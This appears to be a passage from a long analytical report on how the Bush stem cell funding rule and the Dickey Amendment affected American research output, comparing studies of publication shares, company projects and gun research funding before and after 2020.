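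Those derivation shares are based on two, five and 30 American papers. Two papers are too few for a baseline, so the drop from 25% to 14% is weak evidence by itself. A better comparison is with the rest of American stem cell research in the same years. From 2002 to 2005, Americans published about 30% of all embryonic stem cell papers. At that rate they would have published about 11 derivation papers, but they published five. Moon and Cho calculate that chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 50.

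Four of those five papers had foreign co-authors. Over the whole period, 70% of American derivation papers did, compared with 37% of differentiation papers and 23% of RNA interference papers. American derivation researchers also tended to collaborate with scientists in countries with more permissive laws.

The Dickey–Wicker Amendment already barred federal money for derivation before Bush's rule, although Moon and Cho attribute the loss to a ban by Bush. Bush's rule extended the ban to research on new lines. American scientists could still study those lines with other money if they kept that work separate, but many American laboratories could not easily use a new line that a private donor paid for after August 2001.

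Another possible reason Americans made few new lines is that they had enough. Moon and Cho reply that few of the approved lines were usable and that researchers regularly worked with only four. But researchers would also have relied on four lines if four were enough for most experiments. The New Atlantis had made a similar argument, citing the finding that most papers worldwide used lines eligible under Bush's rule. This explanation fits less well with the fact that laboratories in Israel, Britain and China, which had access to the same old lines, went on making new ones.

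Vakili and colleagues accept that the rule reduced American derivation work. They argue that the reduction barely shows in the total because derivation accounts for less than a tenth of the papers, the American shortfall in derivation was only six percentage points over the whole period, and Americans often did this work with foreign researchers.

### Why the answers differ

The two main studies measure different periods. Vakili and colleagues count 1,847 papers by 2010, but only 42 of them appeared in the five years after the first one was published in November 1998. The years of the largest loss account for about 2% of their papers, so the American share for the whole period would hardly have changed even if Americans had published nothing in those years. The yearly estimates by Furman and colleagues show the early loss because they compare each year's output with a prediction for that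 year.

The two groups nearly agree on the American share of embryonic stem cell work. Over the whole period that Furman and colleagues studied, 35% of the citations to the 16 founding papers came from American papers, and Vakili's figure is 34%. They disagree about the American share of RNA interference work, which is 46% by Furman and colleagues' measure and 34% by Vakili's. Furman and colleagues therefore find Americans well below their usual level in stem cell research, while Vakili finds no gap.

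The years the studies cover explain part of this. The American share of RNA interference research fell as the field spread around the world, from 47% in 1998–2001 to 34% in 2006–2008, according to Moon and Cho. A study that runs to 2010, with most of its papers from the later years, therefore compares American stem cell research with a lower benchmark than a study that stops in 2007.

Counting papers also gives a different baseline from counting citations. In Moon and Cho's data, the American share of embryonic stem cell papers rose from 22% to 31% while the American share in RNA interference fell. But the 22% comes from only 14 American papers published between 1998 and 2001, so it would be unwise to use a difference-in-differences on these shares to argue that the Americans gained ground under Bush's rule. Furman and colleagues have more data from the early years because hundreds of papers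 cited the founding articles before the rule took effect.

Citation counts, on the other hand, include research that did not use the cells. Löser, Schirm and colleagues (2010), in *Human Embryonic Stem Cell Lines and Their Use in International Research*, counted only papers that described experiments on human embryonic stem cells, and found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2008. Löser, Kobold and colleagues (2012), in *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells*, report that the American contribution stayed high throughout. Moon and Cho report that Löser and colleagues have suggested this difference in definition may explain the disagreement, because American research seems to decline if one counts papers that cite the founding work but to hold steady if one counts papers that derive or use the cells. If so, the loss may have been largest among scientists in neighbouring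 fields, who would have built on the discovery if federal grants had made it easy.

Both studies suggest that American researchers fell well short of their usual share while the field was small but recovered as it grew, ending with a share close to the one they had in similar fields. The evidence does not support the claim that the United States lost its lead, since Britain, in second place, had 8% of the papers in Vakili's count. It also does not show that the rule was harmless. People who enter a new field early may shape it in ways that a count of papers misses, and none of these studies measures that.

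It is also less clear that the recovery lasted. *The Race Is On* (DeRouen, McCormick and colleagues, 2012) found that publication by American laboratories was slowing compared with foreign ones, and then declined in 2010, after Obama had lifted the limit. One possible reason is that American laboratories were moving to reprogrammed cells, but scientists abroad had the same option.

### Companies developing cell therapies

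Cell therapies are treatments that put living cells into a patient. In *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization*, Huang and Jong (2014) followed several hundred such projects at companies around the world to see whether limiting public money for research also affected private business. In 2002 American companies took 26 new projects into trials and foreign companies took five. By 2005 foreign companies led with 24 projects to the Americans' ten, but by 2006 the Americans were ahead again.

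Most cell therapies do not use embryonic cells, and in 43% of these projects the cells came from the patients themselves. The rule could hardly have affected such projects directly. Huang and Jong suggest that investors and business partners lost confidence in the whole area when the government withdrew support from part of it. The timing does not fit this explanation perfectly, because American companies had a strong year in 2002, the year after the rule. Investors may have reacted slowly, or the drop may have had other causes. Comparing American companies with foreign ones accounts for causes that affected both equally, but not for a shortage of capital that was worse in the United States.

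Huang and Jong also found that among projects begun between 2001 and 2003, 92% of the American ones failed, compared with 85% of the foreign ones. That group included only 52 American projects, so the gap amounts to about four projects. It is clearly significant only after adjusting for features of the projects, such as how long they lasted and how many trials the company ran. Before 2001 the failure rates were about the same, and among projects begun between 2004 and 2008, the American ones failed less often.

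The published version of the study, *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (Huang and Jong, 2019), has a larger sample of 570 projects. It again found that American companies started fewer projects and dropped more of them after the policy changed, and that this reversed once the outlook for public funding improved. Jong warned in Universiteit Leiden's *How public money for science leads to new medicines* (2019) that it is always hard to draw general conclusions from individual cases.

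The two accounts differ on when the companies recovered. In the 2014 paper, American companies were leading again by 2006, which Huang and Jong attribute to new state programmes, above all California's. In the Leiden interview, the numbers rise again when Obama lifts the limit in 2009. The earlier date would mean that companies responded to state money while Bush's rule was still in force, and the later date would mean that they waited for the federal limit to be lifted.

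## How did the Dickey Amendment reduce gun research without banning it?

The Dickey Amendment bars the CDC from using its injury-prevention money to promote gun control, but it does not mention research. It gave gun researchers no clear test of what was allowed, whereas under the stem cell rule scientists could check whether a cell line existed on 9 August 2001. Groups on opposite sides of the gun debate agree that the amendment is not a research ban. *Anti-gun Democrats Press for Publicly Funded Gun Control Advocacy* (2019), from NRA-ILA, the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA), complains that journalists and academics falsely describe it as one. *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding*, from Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, also accepts that it does not legally prohibit research. The CDC nearly stopped funding gun studies anyway,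 because its officials had reason to think that Congress would punish the agency if it continued.

### The study that made the injury centre a target

The CDC's National Center for Injury Prevention and Control studies car crashes, fires, drownings, falls, poisonings, suicide and homicide. In FY1996 it spent $2.6 million of its budget of about $43 million on research into shootings. Its staff studied guns the way they studied other causes of injury, by counting the injuries, looking for what raised the risk, and testing remedies.

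*Gun ownership as a risk factor for homicide in the home* (Kellermann, Rivara, Rushforth et al.), the best-known gun study the CDC funded, appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in October 1993. It examined whether a gun in the house protects or endangers the people who live there. The study covered three counties, in Tennessee, Ohio and Washington, that had 1,860 homicides, 444 of them in the victim's home. Kellermann and his colleagues interviewed someone who could answer on each victim's behalf and compared the answers with those of a neighbour of the same sex, race and age range, which gave them 388 matched pairs.

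Victims' households more often included someone who used drugs, had an arrest record, or had been hurt in a fight at home. After adjusting for these differences, the researchers found that the odds of keeping a gun were 2.7 times as high for victims as for their neighbours, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 4.4. Nearly all of the extra risk was of being killed by a relative or intimate acquaintance.

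John Lott, an economist who opposes most gun control, explained the main objection to Congress in *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (2019). He said that a comparison of people who had died with similar neighbours who had not would show that the dead had more often been in hospital, even though hospitals had not killed them. In the same way, people may buy guns because they are already in danger. The adjustments for arrests, drugs and fights deal with part of this problem, but they can't account for a threat that the interviewers did not ask about.

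Lott also testified that the household's own gun was the murder weapon in only eight of the 444 cases. NRA-ILA's account of the same hearing gives his figure as 14%, or about 62 cases, so it is unclear which figure he considers correct. Kellermann answered his critics in 1998 by citing a University of Washington study, which found that legal handgun buyers had a higher risk of violent death for a long time afterwards. A temporary threat that prompted the purchase would not easily explain a lasting increase, but the increase could still reflect buyers whose lives were dangerous throughout.

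While this argument continued, gun control groups were already using the findings to argue for the Brady bill, which required background checks on handgun buyers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Homes With Guns Have Bigger Risk of Homicide, Study Finds* (1993). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research* (2017) reports that Kellermann later recalled a note from the NRA's research coordinator saying he had "graduated" to his own named file at headquarters. Opponents of gun control then campaigned to abolish the injury centre, as Congressional Digest recounts, and accepted the rider when that failed.

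### Was the CDC campaigning?

The amendment's supporters most often quote Patrick O'Carroll, a CDC official, as proof that the CDC had made up its mind in advance. He reportedly said in 1989 that his section would "systematically build a case that owning firearms causes death". FEE, a free-market foundation, quotes a version from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that includes his remark that gun control "was not the specific reason" for creating the section. The gun industry's trade association, NSSF (2018), omits that remark and adds a sentence about "political realities". In both versions he seems to know what the research will find.

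*Public Health Pot Shots*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, alleged that every firearm study the CDC had funded since 1985 favoured stricter gun control. That allegation alone doesn't show whether the CDC chose grantees for their opinions or careful studies tended to support stricter control. The article also includes the CDC's denials. Mark Rosenberg, who later directed the injury centre, told a critic in 1991 that scientists' understanding of the role of firearms in violence was "rudimentary".

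Critics had better evidence for their complaints about CDC spending outside the studies. In a House debate on 11 July 1996 (Congressional Record, 1996), Bob Barr, a Georgia Republican, described a newsletter, partly funded by the CDC, that encouraged readers to picket and lobby. He said the CDC's director had agreed this was improper. Jay Dickey, the Arkansas Republican, described a conference on handgun violence whose organisers had turned a doctor away because his organisation did not share their beliefs. He said the injury centre sponsored the organisers.

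Defenders of the centre replied that it neither lobbied nor made policy. Nita Lowey, a New York Democrat, said the programme had passed reviews by the GAO, the National Academy of Sciences and the health department's inspector general. John Porter, the Republican who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the CDC's budget, asked why the centre should study how people use cars and not how they use guns.

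The complaint about the newsletter is legitimate. If Barr described it correctly, taxpayers had paid for political organising, and the CDC's director did not defend it. But federal law already prohibited grantees from lobbying with public money, so Congress did not need a new rule to stop the newsletter. The newsletter is also not evidence about whether Kellermann's odds ratio was right.

### One sentence and $2.6 million

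Congress responded with a sentence in the appropriations law of 30 September 1996 and an instruction in the accompanying report. The sentence bars the CDC from using its injury-prevention funds "to advocate or promote gun control".

Dickey may not have written the wording of the amendment named after him. According to David Obey, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, Dickey first proposed a provision that would have stopped the research. Obey voted against it, then sponsored the milder wording with Bob Livingston, the committee's Republican chairman. In its report, the committee accepted that the CDC might need to collect data on gun violence, and asked for objective research and impartial peer review. It also said the CDC had no role in discouraging "responsible private gun ownership". In *Spending bill's gun research line* (Greenberg, 2018), Rosenberg says people at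 the time saw the amendment as a compromise because it let nervous members of Congress keep funding the rest of the centre's work.

At Dickey's request, the House committee took $2.6 million from the injury centre, the amount the centre had spent on gun research the year before, and gave it to a programme that trained health workers for underserved areas. Lowey and Michael Castle, a Delaware Republican, tried to restore the money. Obey opposed them, saying that rural areas needed it more and that the gun programme had become too controversial.

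Congress restored the centre's $2.6 million in the final law, but the accompanying report directed the CDC to spend the same sum on traumatic brain injury. Like most report language, this did not bind the agency, but the Congressional Research Service's *Firearms-Related Appropriations Riders* (2019) notes that the CDC might have faced political consequences for ignoring it. The CDC complied. When the GAO asked about the episode twenty years later, CDC officials described it as a budget cut.

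### Why officials stopped funding gun studies

Suppose a CDC grantee compares states that require a permit to buy a handgun with states that don't, and finds fewer murders in the states that require one. It is unclear whether she would be promoting gun control if she published the result, if she wrote that other states might consider permits, or if a campaign group quoted her. If she had found no difference, nobody would have accused her of promoting gun control. So an official who approves such a grant can't tell in advance whether critics will call it advocacy, because that depends partly on the result. Ladapo, Rodwin and colleagues write in *Scientific Publications on Firearms in Youth Before and After Congressional Action* that the amendment left CDC officials and researchers uncertain about what they could study.

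Congress did not define "advocate or promote" in 1996. When it revised the rider for FY2003 to forbid using funds "in whole or in part" to advocate or promote gun control, the negotiators explained that they meant lobbying for or against specific legislation. The CDC's *Letter to Grantees* then adopted a similar definition and confirmed that the agency could fund objective research on gun injuries. This might have reassured grantees, but the letter also warned them not to "give the appearance" of using CDC money for anything prohibited, and they could not control how their work would appear to a hostile reader.

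Members of Congress could also burden research centres without proving that anyone had broken the rule. Rosenberg told The Politic's *The Right to Research* that the amendment allowed members to write to centres and accuse them of violating it, and that a reply could take months of work. Employees who knowingly spend federal money without authority also risk fines, suspension and, in principle, prison. The bigger worry was the budget, because the NRA and its allies had just tried to abolish the entire centre over a programme that took up 6% of its money.

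A rough calculation makes the problem clearer. The centre's FY1996 budget was $43.19 million. Imagine an official deciding whether to put $2.6 million of general injury money into gun studies the following year, and suppose that doing so would add these risks to any the centre already faces. **The probabilities are invented.**

| What Congress does in response | Invented probability | Loss to the centre | Probability × loss |
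|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | $0 | $0 |
| Cuts the centre's budget by a quarter | 10% | $10.80 million | $1.08 million |
| Abolishes the centre | 5% | $43.19 million | $2.16 million |
| Total | 100% | | $3.24 million |

The expected loss is larger than the whole gun programme, even though the official thinks Congress will probably do nothing. If abolition were the only danger, a 6% chance of it would be enough to make the expected loss equal the $2.6 million.

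In practice, an even smaller risk of abolition would justify turning the gun studies down, because the official can spend the $2.6 million on preventing falls or fires instead. He loses only the extra value of gun research over that other work. If he thinks a dollar spent on gun research does 50% more good, he loses the equivalent of $1.3 million by declining, and a 3% chance of abolition outweighs that.

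Making the programme smaller would not have helped much, because one $300,000 study with an unwelcome result could provoke the same hearing as ten such studies. Gun research was so small a part of the budget that officials could give it up to protect everything else. If it had been half of the centre's work, the risk might have been worth taking.

CDC officials similarly told the GAO in 2017 that they had never read the rider as forbidding research. They said they had limited gun studies because they had lost the $2.6 million and had learned that further cuts were possible if the research continued. David Hemenway, who directs an injury research centre at Harvard, told Greenberg that the CDC expected Congress to summon it and threaten its funding if a study suggested that more guns were bad for public health.

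The CDC kept funding some gun studies for a short while after the amendment, but the money fell sharply after Rosenberg lost his job as director in 1999. The choice of director evidently mattered, because Rosenberg had been willing to take a risk that others were not.

NRA-ILA argues instead that the rider hurt the prospects only of researchers who wanted to push gun control. If so, we would expect the CDC to have kept funding neutral studies of controversial questions. In *Proposed budget allows CDC to study gun violence, researchers skeptical* (MPR News, 2018), Daniel Webster, a gun researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said the agency would study uncontroversial measures, such as mediating disputes between gangs, but not other kinds of solution. His account is more consistent with officials avoiding a subject than with officials screening out biased applicants.

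The NIH, which has been subject to the same wording since FY2012, offers a comparison, though not a controlled one. Its officials told the GAO that they did not find the wording as limiting, and they continued to support a broad range of research on violence, including firearm safety. But the NIH is far larger than the injury centre, and Congress had never taken away its gun research money as a warning. The wording seems to have frightened officials much more at the injury centre, where Congress had already done so.

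### Why permission was not enough

An NIH institute funded a study in 2009 on whether carrying a gun raises or lowers the risk of being shot. In the FY2012 appropriations law, passed in December 2011, Congress extended the rider to every agency in the health department, including the NIH. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames the NRA for the extension.

A year later a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In January 2013 President Obama told the CDC to study the causes and prevention of gun violence, or pay others to do so. *CDC Statements Resurrect Concerns Over Agency's Past Anti-gun Advocacy* (2022), an article in the NRA magazine *America's 1st Freedom*, quotes the accompanying plan's statement that "research on gun violence is not advocacy". The order was "subject to the availability of appropriations". Obama proposed $10 million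 for the CDC, but Congress did not provide dedicated money.

The House Appropriations Committee then took the opposite view. In 2015 it voted 32–19 against Lowey's attempt to remove the rider, according to The Trace (2015), a news site that covers gun violence. The Republican majority wrote in its report that the rider was meant to prevent even data collection if somebody could later use the results to justify limits on access to guns. This went far beyond the text. But the committee wrote the CDC's budget, so an official who had relied on Obama's reading in 2013 now had to worry about how the committee would react. Two years later the committee went back to the plain wording.

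By then Dickey had changed his mind. After he questioned Rosenberg harshly at a 1996 hearing, one of his assistants invited Rosenberg to talk about the data. The two men met and talked about their children instead of guns. They became close friends and wrote together in the *Washington Post*. In 2015 Dickey told the Huffington Post that he wished "we had started the proper research and kept it going all this time", and added, "I have regrets." He had left Congress long before, and it continued to renew the rider every year.

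In March 2018, a month after a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida, Congress published a clarification with its spending law, noting that the health secretary had said the CDC "has the authority to conduct research on the causes of gun violence". Stephanie Murphy, the Florida Democrat who had worked for the new language, said it effectively repealed the Dickey Amendment. The researchers Greenberg consulted thought that went too far. Webster pointed out that the rider had never stopped the CDC from spending its money on gun studies, and that Congress had provided no new money for them. The CDC had told a senator in 2016 that it could lawfully fund such work.

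Clarification could reduce an official's fear of breaking the law, but it did little about his fear of losing money. If it halved both of the invented risks above, the expected loss would fall to $1.62 million, which is still more than the $1.3 million of extra value from choosing gun research. Murphy's office suggested that the CDC could draw on its funds for injury prevention or youth violence, but that would have left less for other projects in those fields. Later in 2018 the House committee rejected Lowey's proposal to give the CDC $10 million for gun research by 32 votes to 20, according to Firearms Owners Against Crime. That vote would hardly have persuaded officials that the committee now wanted the work done.

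Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, said the agency was ready to do the research if Congress gave it additional funding. In November 2018 Democrats won the House. The following March the subcommittee that writes the CDC's budget held its first hearing on the subject since 1996, as Rasouli reported in *House Subcommittee Holds First Gun Injury Prevention Hearing in Over 20 Years*. Rosa DeLauro, who had argued for restoring the $2.6 million in the 1996 debate, chaired the hearing.

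For FY2020 Congress provided $25 million specifically for research on gun violence, half for the CDC and half for the NIH. Officials could now fund gun studies without taking money from other programmes, and refusing to fund them would have been riskier than funding them. The CDC announced its first 16 projects in 2020.

Congress kept the rider. Rosenberg did not want it repealed, because it let members vote for the research while assuring voters who owned guns that none of the money would promote gun control. Some opponents wanted a stricter rule once the research had funding. In November 2023, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 118–13* (Miller-Meeks, 2023) proposed an actual ban, which would have forbidden the CDC to "conduct or support any firearm injury and mortality prevention research".

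## How much gun research was lost, and did it return with the money?

Gun research shrank much less than its federal funding, and it began to grow again several years before Congress set aside money for it. Gurrey, McCauley and colleagues (2021), in *Firearm-related research articles in health sciences by funding status and type*, report that CDC spending on gun research had fallen by 96% by 2012. That would leave about $100,000 of the $2.6 million the agency spent in FY1996. Even Lott, who told Congress in 2019 that gun research "never actually declined", accepts that federal funding fell.

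The disagreement is about how large the loss of gun research papers was. The answer depends on whether one counts the papers, divides them by the total number of scientific papers, or compares them with the number of gunshot deaths.

### What fell by 64%

The most quoted figure comes from a letter by Ted Alcorn, published online in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in November 2016. Alcorn worked for Everytown for Gun Safety, which campaigns for stricter gun laws and supported the study. He identified over 2,000 articles on gun violence from 1960 to 2014 and compared their number over time with the growth of science as a whole. In an interview (Alcorn 2016, *Research Into Gun Violence Plunged Over 15 Year Period*), he said that the share of scientific research devoted to gun violence fell by 64% in the fifteen years after its peak in the 1990s.

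Reports of the finding soon left out the word "share". Everytown for Gun Safety announced in *New Study Finds 64 Percent Decrease in Gun Violence Research* (2016) that articles about gun violence had decreased by 64%. HuffPost first reported that spending had fallen by 64%, then corrected this to publications, which was also wrong because the number of articles was roughly level. Chien, Gakh and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal trend of research related to gun violence from 1981 to 2018*, summarise Alcorn's counts as rising between 1985 and 1999 and then staying flat until 2012.

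Lott testified that the number of gun articles in medical journals hardly changed between 1996 and 2012, while the number of all medical articles rose by 133%. He presented this as a rebuttal of an earlier campaign claim that publishing on guns had fallen by 60%. He was right that the number of gun articles had not fallen by that much. But on his figures, their share of all medical articles fell to 1/2.33, or 43%, of what it had been. That drop of 57% is nearly the same as Alcorn's.

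So the two sides mostly agree about the data but disagree about what would have happened without the amendment. Chien and colleagues estimate that gun research's share of papers rose by about 18% a year from 1984 to 1996. If the field would have at least kept pace with the rest of medicine, more than half of the expected work was missing by 2012. If it would have levelled off anyway, as young fields sometimes do, the loss was much smaller. Neither Alcorn's letter nor Lott's testimony can settle this, because neither includes a comparison field like those the economists used for stem cells.

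### Did the number of papers fall too?

Gurrey and colleagues provide the best test of Lott's claim that the amount of research never declined. They searched PubMed, the main index of biomedical journals, for original studies of gun injury or violence in the United States, and read each one to see who funded it. They left out reports on treating bullet wounds and the CDC's own surveillance reports. Two reviewers checked every article, and 812 qualified.

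| Years | Articles | Declared any funding | Had a federal grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2001 | 46 | 36 | 22 |
| 2002–2003 | 55 | 38 | 16 |
| 2004–2005 | 52 | 32 | 13 |
| 2006–2007 | 35 | 23 | 9 |
| 2008–2009 | 25 | 19 | 11 |
| 2010–2011 | 39 | 24 | 10 |
| 2012–2013 | 52 | 24 | 7 |
| 2014–2015 | 89 | 39 | 20 |
| 2016–2017 | 156 | 77 | 44 |
| 2018–2019 | 263 | 141 | 69 |

By this count, original research fell by more than half between 2002–2003 and 2008–2009. It had returned to its old level by 2012–2013, so comparing only the beginning and end of the period shows no change. Lott's comparison of page counts has the same problem. He counted 459 pages of gun research in medical journals in 1996, 753 in 2002 and 456 in 2012, and described this as virtually no net decrease. That is true from 1996 to 2012, but the number of pages fell by 39% between 2002 and 2012.

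Gurrey's count has no baseline from before 1996. It starts in 2000 because the researchers wanted to leave out papers funded by grants from before the amendment, and they allowed three years for this. The numbers are also small enough that a few busy authors could noticeably change a two-year total.

Lott seems to have used a much broader definition of a gun article. He found 196 in 2014 alone, while Gurrey and colleagues found 89 in 2014 and 2015 together. This probably helps explain why they disagree about how much of the research had federal funding. Lott says that only 3.3% of the gun papers published from 2000 to 2013 did, and concludes that the field never depended on federal money. In Gurrey's table, 88 of the 304 articles from those years had a federal grant, which is 29%. Commentaries and case reports rarely need grants, so including them would lower the federal share. Gurrey and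 colleagues also found that 30% of articles did not state whether they had funding, so their figure may be somewhat low.

The damage shows most clearly in articles with a federal grant, which fell from 22 in 2000–2001 to seven in 2012–2013, while articles without one rose from 24 to 45. Researchers with other money, or none, kept the total up. Lott argues that this is no great loss, since most social science uses existing data and universities pay professors partly to do research. He has a point about studies that reanalyse death certificates or crime statistics, but the hundreds of interviews in Kellermann's homicide study needed a budget. Counting papers gives both kinds of study equal weight, and Gurrey and colleagues say that they did not judge quality.

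Lott also objects that medical journals leave out the work of economists and criminologists. A count of medical articles would exaggerate the loss if gun research had moved to other disciplines. Chien and colleagues searched the Web of Science, a database that covers most disciplines, and sorted the American gun papers into clinical, life, and social and behavioural sciences. Across all three, they found that the share of papers about guns fell by 8.4% a year from 2002 to 2011, or about 54% in total. The decline was steeper in the social and behavioural sciences, at 9.8% a year from 2001 to 2011, so these fields were not making up for the loss in medicine.

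That finding also makes it harder to blame the amendment for the whole decline. Social scientists can get health department grants, as Chien and colleagues point out, but they also have other funders, including the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the Justice Department's research agency, which the rider did not cover. If the CDC's retreat had been the only cause, we would expect the steepest decline in the fields that depended most on CDC funding.

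The decline started in 2002, six years after Congress passed the amendment, but the amendment could still have caused it. The CDC went on funding some studies until about 1999, and Lott assumes that a grant takes about three years to produce papers, as does Gurrey's team. Gun deaths also fell by more than a quarter between 1993 and 2000, so scientists, editors and donors may have lost interest. Chien and colleagues call the decline consistent with the loss of federal funds and leave the exact causes to later work.

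### How much research should there have been?

Ladapo and colleagues measured the loss in 2013 by comparing papers on firearms and young people with papers on other leading causes of death, before and after Congress acted. Papers on firearms increased less than expected between 1991 and 2010, according to a later summary in Stark and Shah (2017), *Funding and Publication of Research on Gun Violence*. This design is the closest to a difference-in-differences, but shootings fell after 1993 and the other causes of death were not affected, so any resulting slowdown in gun research would look like an effect of the amendment. The study also covers only research on the young.

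Stark and Shah instead estimated how much research one would expect given how many people guns kill. For each of 30 leading causes of death, they collected the death rate from 2004 to 2014 and the federal grants and published papers from 2004 to 2015. They then fitted one line that predicts funding from the death rate and another that predicts papers. Guns killed about 350,000 Americans from 2004 to 2014, or 10.4 per 100,000 people a year, and the lines show how much research a cause of death of that size would typically attract.

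| | Predicted | Observed | Observed as a share of predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding | $1.4 billion | $22 million | 22 ÷ 1,400 = 1.6% |
| Papers | 38,897 | 1,738 | 1,738 ÷ 38,897 = 4.5% |

Relative to deaths, guns were the least studied of the 30 causes and the second least funded, after falls.

These percentages describe a gap during one period, but people often quote them as if they measured the loss caused by the amendment. The predicted funding averages about $117 million a year over twelve years. The CDC programme that Congress attacked had cost $2.6 million a year, which is 2% of that, or 3% after adjusting for inflation. So gun research was probably already far below the predicted level before 1996, and restoring the old programme would have closed little of the gap. The programme was young and might have grown, as research on car crashes did, but the study has no data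 from before 2004 that would show this.

Deaths are also an imperfect guide to how much a government should spend on research. Lott objects that Stark and Shah assume a dollar of research is worth the same for heart disease as for shootings, and that studies of disease may need expensive laboratories. Both objections are fair, since a trial of a heart drug costs far more than a comparison of state gun laws, and equal funding per death would not be a sensible target. He also objects that they counted only federal money. This applies to their funding figure, but their count of 1,738 papers included research paid for by any source.

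Research on car crashes is a better comparison for gun research than research on disease, since it also deals with injuries and behaviour. Cars killed about 415,000 people in the same period. Crash research also received less federal money than predicted, so some of the funding gap comes from a general neglect of injuries. But researchers published 44,710 papers on crashes, slightly more than the 43,390 predicted, so that neglect cannot explain why there were so few papers about guns.

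The death counts can be unreliable. Stark and Shah noted that sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, killed about as many people as guns and received far more money. They used death certificates, which recorded about 391,000 sepsis deaths over eleven years, but a CDC study had estimated between 168,000 and 381,000 in a single year. Stark told The Trace that if he could rewrite the paper he would perhaps emphasise car crashes instead, because nobody disputes those figures.

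Some corrections would make the gap larger. A measure based on lost years of healthy life would predict more gun research, because gun deaths are concentrated among the young and many more people survive a shooting than die of one. The University of Michigan's *Research on firearm injuries to U.S. children gets 30 times less funding* reports a similar gap for children and teenagers. Over a decade, the government spent about $1 million a year on research into their gun injuries, or $597 for each death, compared with $195,500 for each child who died of cancer. The gun funding was 3.3% of what the researchers thought it would take to match other causes of death.

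### What happened after the money came back

Congress began providing $25 million a year for gun violence research in FY2020. In February 2024, John Lin, Megan Ranney and colleagues published a research letter in *JAMA Surgery* comparing the three years before the new money (2017–2019) with the first three years of it (2020–2022). They searched grants, registered clinical trials and publications from 1985 to 2022, and found that the number of trials rose by 90% and papers by 86% between the two periods. Federal funding rose from about $30 million to about $150 million, according to Yale Daily News' *Study shows impact of federal funding on gun violence research*.

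The $150 million is twice what Congress had set aside for those three years. A follow-up by the same team, Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Public health and criminal justice funding for firearm injury prevention research*, shows where the rest came from. The NIH awarded about $33.5 million a year, well over twice its half of the $25 million, and the CDC awarded $16.3 million. With three smaller funders, the total was about $53.7 million a year. (The article's text gives $536,600, but that is a slip in the units.)

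Other counts of federal grants produced different totals. The Trace (2024) found at least $137.1 million across 127 projects since 2020, and $24.5 million in the five years before. The Trace, Lott, and Stark and Shah all took their figures from the same government database, Federal RePORTER.

| Who counted | Years | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stark and Shah | 2004–2015 | $22 million | $1.8 million |
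| The Trace | 2005–2015 | Under $5.5 million | Under $0.5 million |
| Lott | 2008–2014 | $21 million | $3.0 million |
| Lott | 2015–2018 | $43 million | $10.8 million |
| The Trace | 2015–2019 | $24.5 million | $4.9 million |
| *JAMA Surgery* letter | 2017–2019 | About $30 million | About $10 million |
| *JAMA Surgery* letter | 2020–2022 | About $150 million | About $50 million |
| The Trace | 2020–2024 | $137 million | $27 million |

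The totals differ mainly because people disagree about what counts as gun research. Before 2020, most of the money went to broader projects on subjects such as suicide or alcohol that might cover firearms only incidentally, and anyone counting had to decide whether to include them. Under any definition, funding rose about fivefold around 2020. It had begun to rise around 2015, when neither Congress nor the CDC had a dedicated gun research budget. By Lott's count, 89% of the money from 2015 to 2018 came from the NIH.

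HealthDay's *U.S. research into gun violence is growing, thanks to new federal funding* (2024) reported that the new money "caused" the rise in trials and papers. In CNN's *As Guns Rise to Leading Cause of Death Among US Children* (2024), Ranney more cautiously described a "huge correlation". There are several reasons to be careful about claiming that the money caused the rise, at least for the papers.

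Research was already growing quickly. Chien and colleagues estimate that the share of papers about guns rose by 20.4% a year from 2011 to 2018. Three more years at that rate would have raised the share by 75%, and the number of papers by more, because the literature as a whole was also growing. The actual increase of 86% is therefore about what one would have predicted in 2018 without knowing about the new money. In Gurrey's narrower count, articles rose by 69% in two years, from 156 in 2016–2017 to 263 in 2018–2019. Only 69 of those 263 had a federal grant.

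The new grants also had little time to produce papers. CNN reported early in 2024 that some researchers the CDC funded in 2020 were only starting to release their findings. Many of the papers from 2020 to 2022 must have come from work that began before the money arrived.

Finally, the money and the papers may have had the same causes. The Parkland shooting in 2018 helped persuade Congress to pay for research, and it may also have persuaded scientists to do it. Gun deaths reached record levels in 2020. Either event could have led to more papers even without the funding.

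HealthDay reported that 47% of the papers reviewed in the *JAMA Surgery* letter had no funding. The NIH had supported 16%, the CDC 11%, and other sources such as foundations 38%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because a paper can have several funders.) These percentages cover all the papers reviewed, including those from the lean years, so we can't tell from them who paid for the recent growth. But since many papers had no funding, we can't assume that a rise in papers requires a rise in funding.

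On the other hand, a fast-growing field may need new money to keep growing. The data are equally consistent with the possibility that the privately funded and unfunded work of the 2010s was about to run out of easy questions, in which case growth would have slowed in 2020 without the grants.

The case is stronger for clinical trials. Trials are expensive, and researchers normally register them before enrolling patients, so a grant should affect the number of trials sooner than the number of papers. Lin and colleagues also found that 27 of the 526 papers supported by federal health agencies were experiments, compared with none of the 60 supported by the NIJ. The number is small, but it suggests that health agencies fund a kind of study that few others do.

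The returning federal money did not cover all the questions that researchers wanted to study. The Trace found that 57 of the 127 projects dealt with gun violence among children and 36 with suicide. In 2018 a panel of leading researchers had said they wanted more work on how guns pass from legal shops to criminals, but the CDC and the NIH had funded no project on this. Three grants dealt with red flag laws, which let a court temporarily take guns from someone it considers dangerous. This partly supports Daniel Webster's 2018 prediction that the CDC would prefer uncontroversial subjects. But the agencies did fund some research on gun laws, including $1 million for Cassandra Crifasi, who works at the same Johns Hopkins centre as Webster, to study whether requiring a permit to buy a gun reduces violence. The Trace's data also leave out the NIJ, which has awarded at least $30 million for gun research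 and is a more natural funder of trafficking studies.

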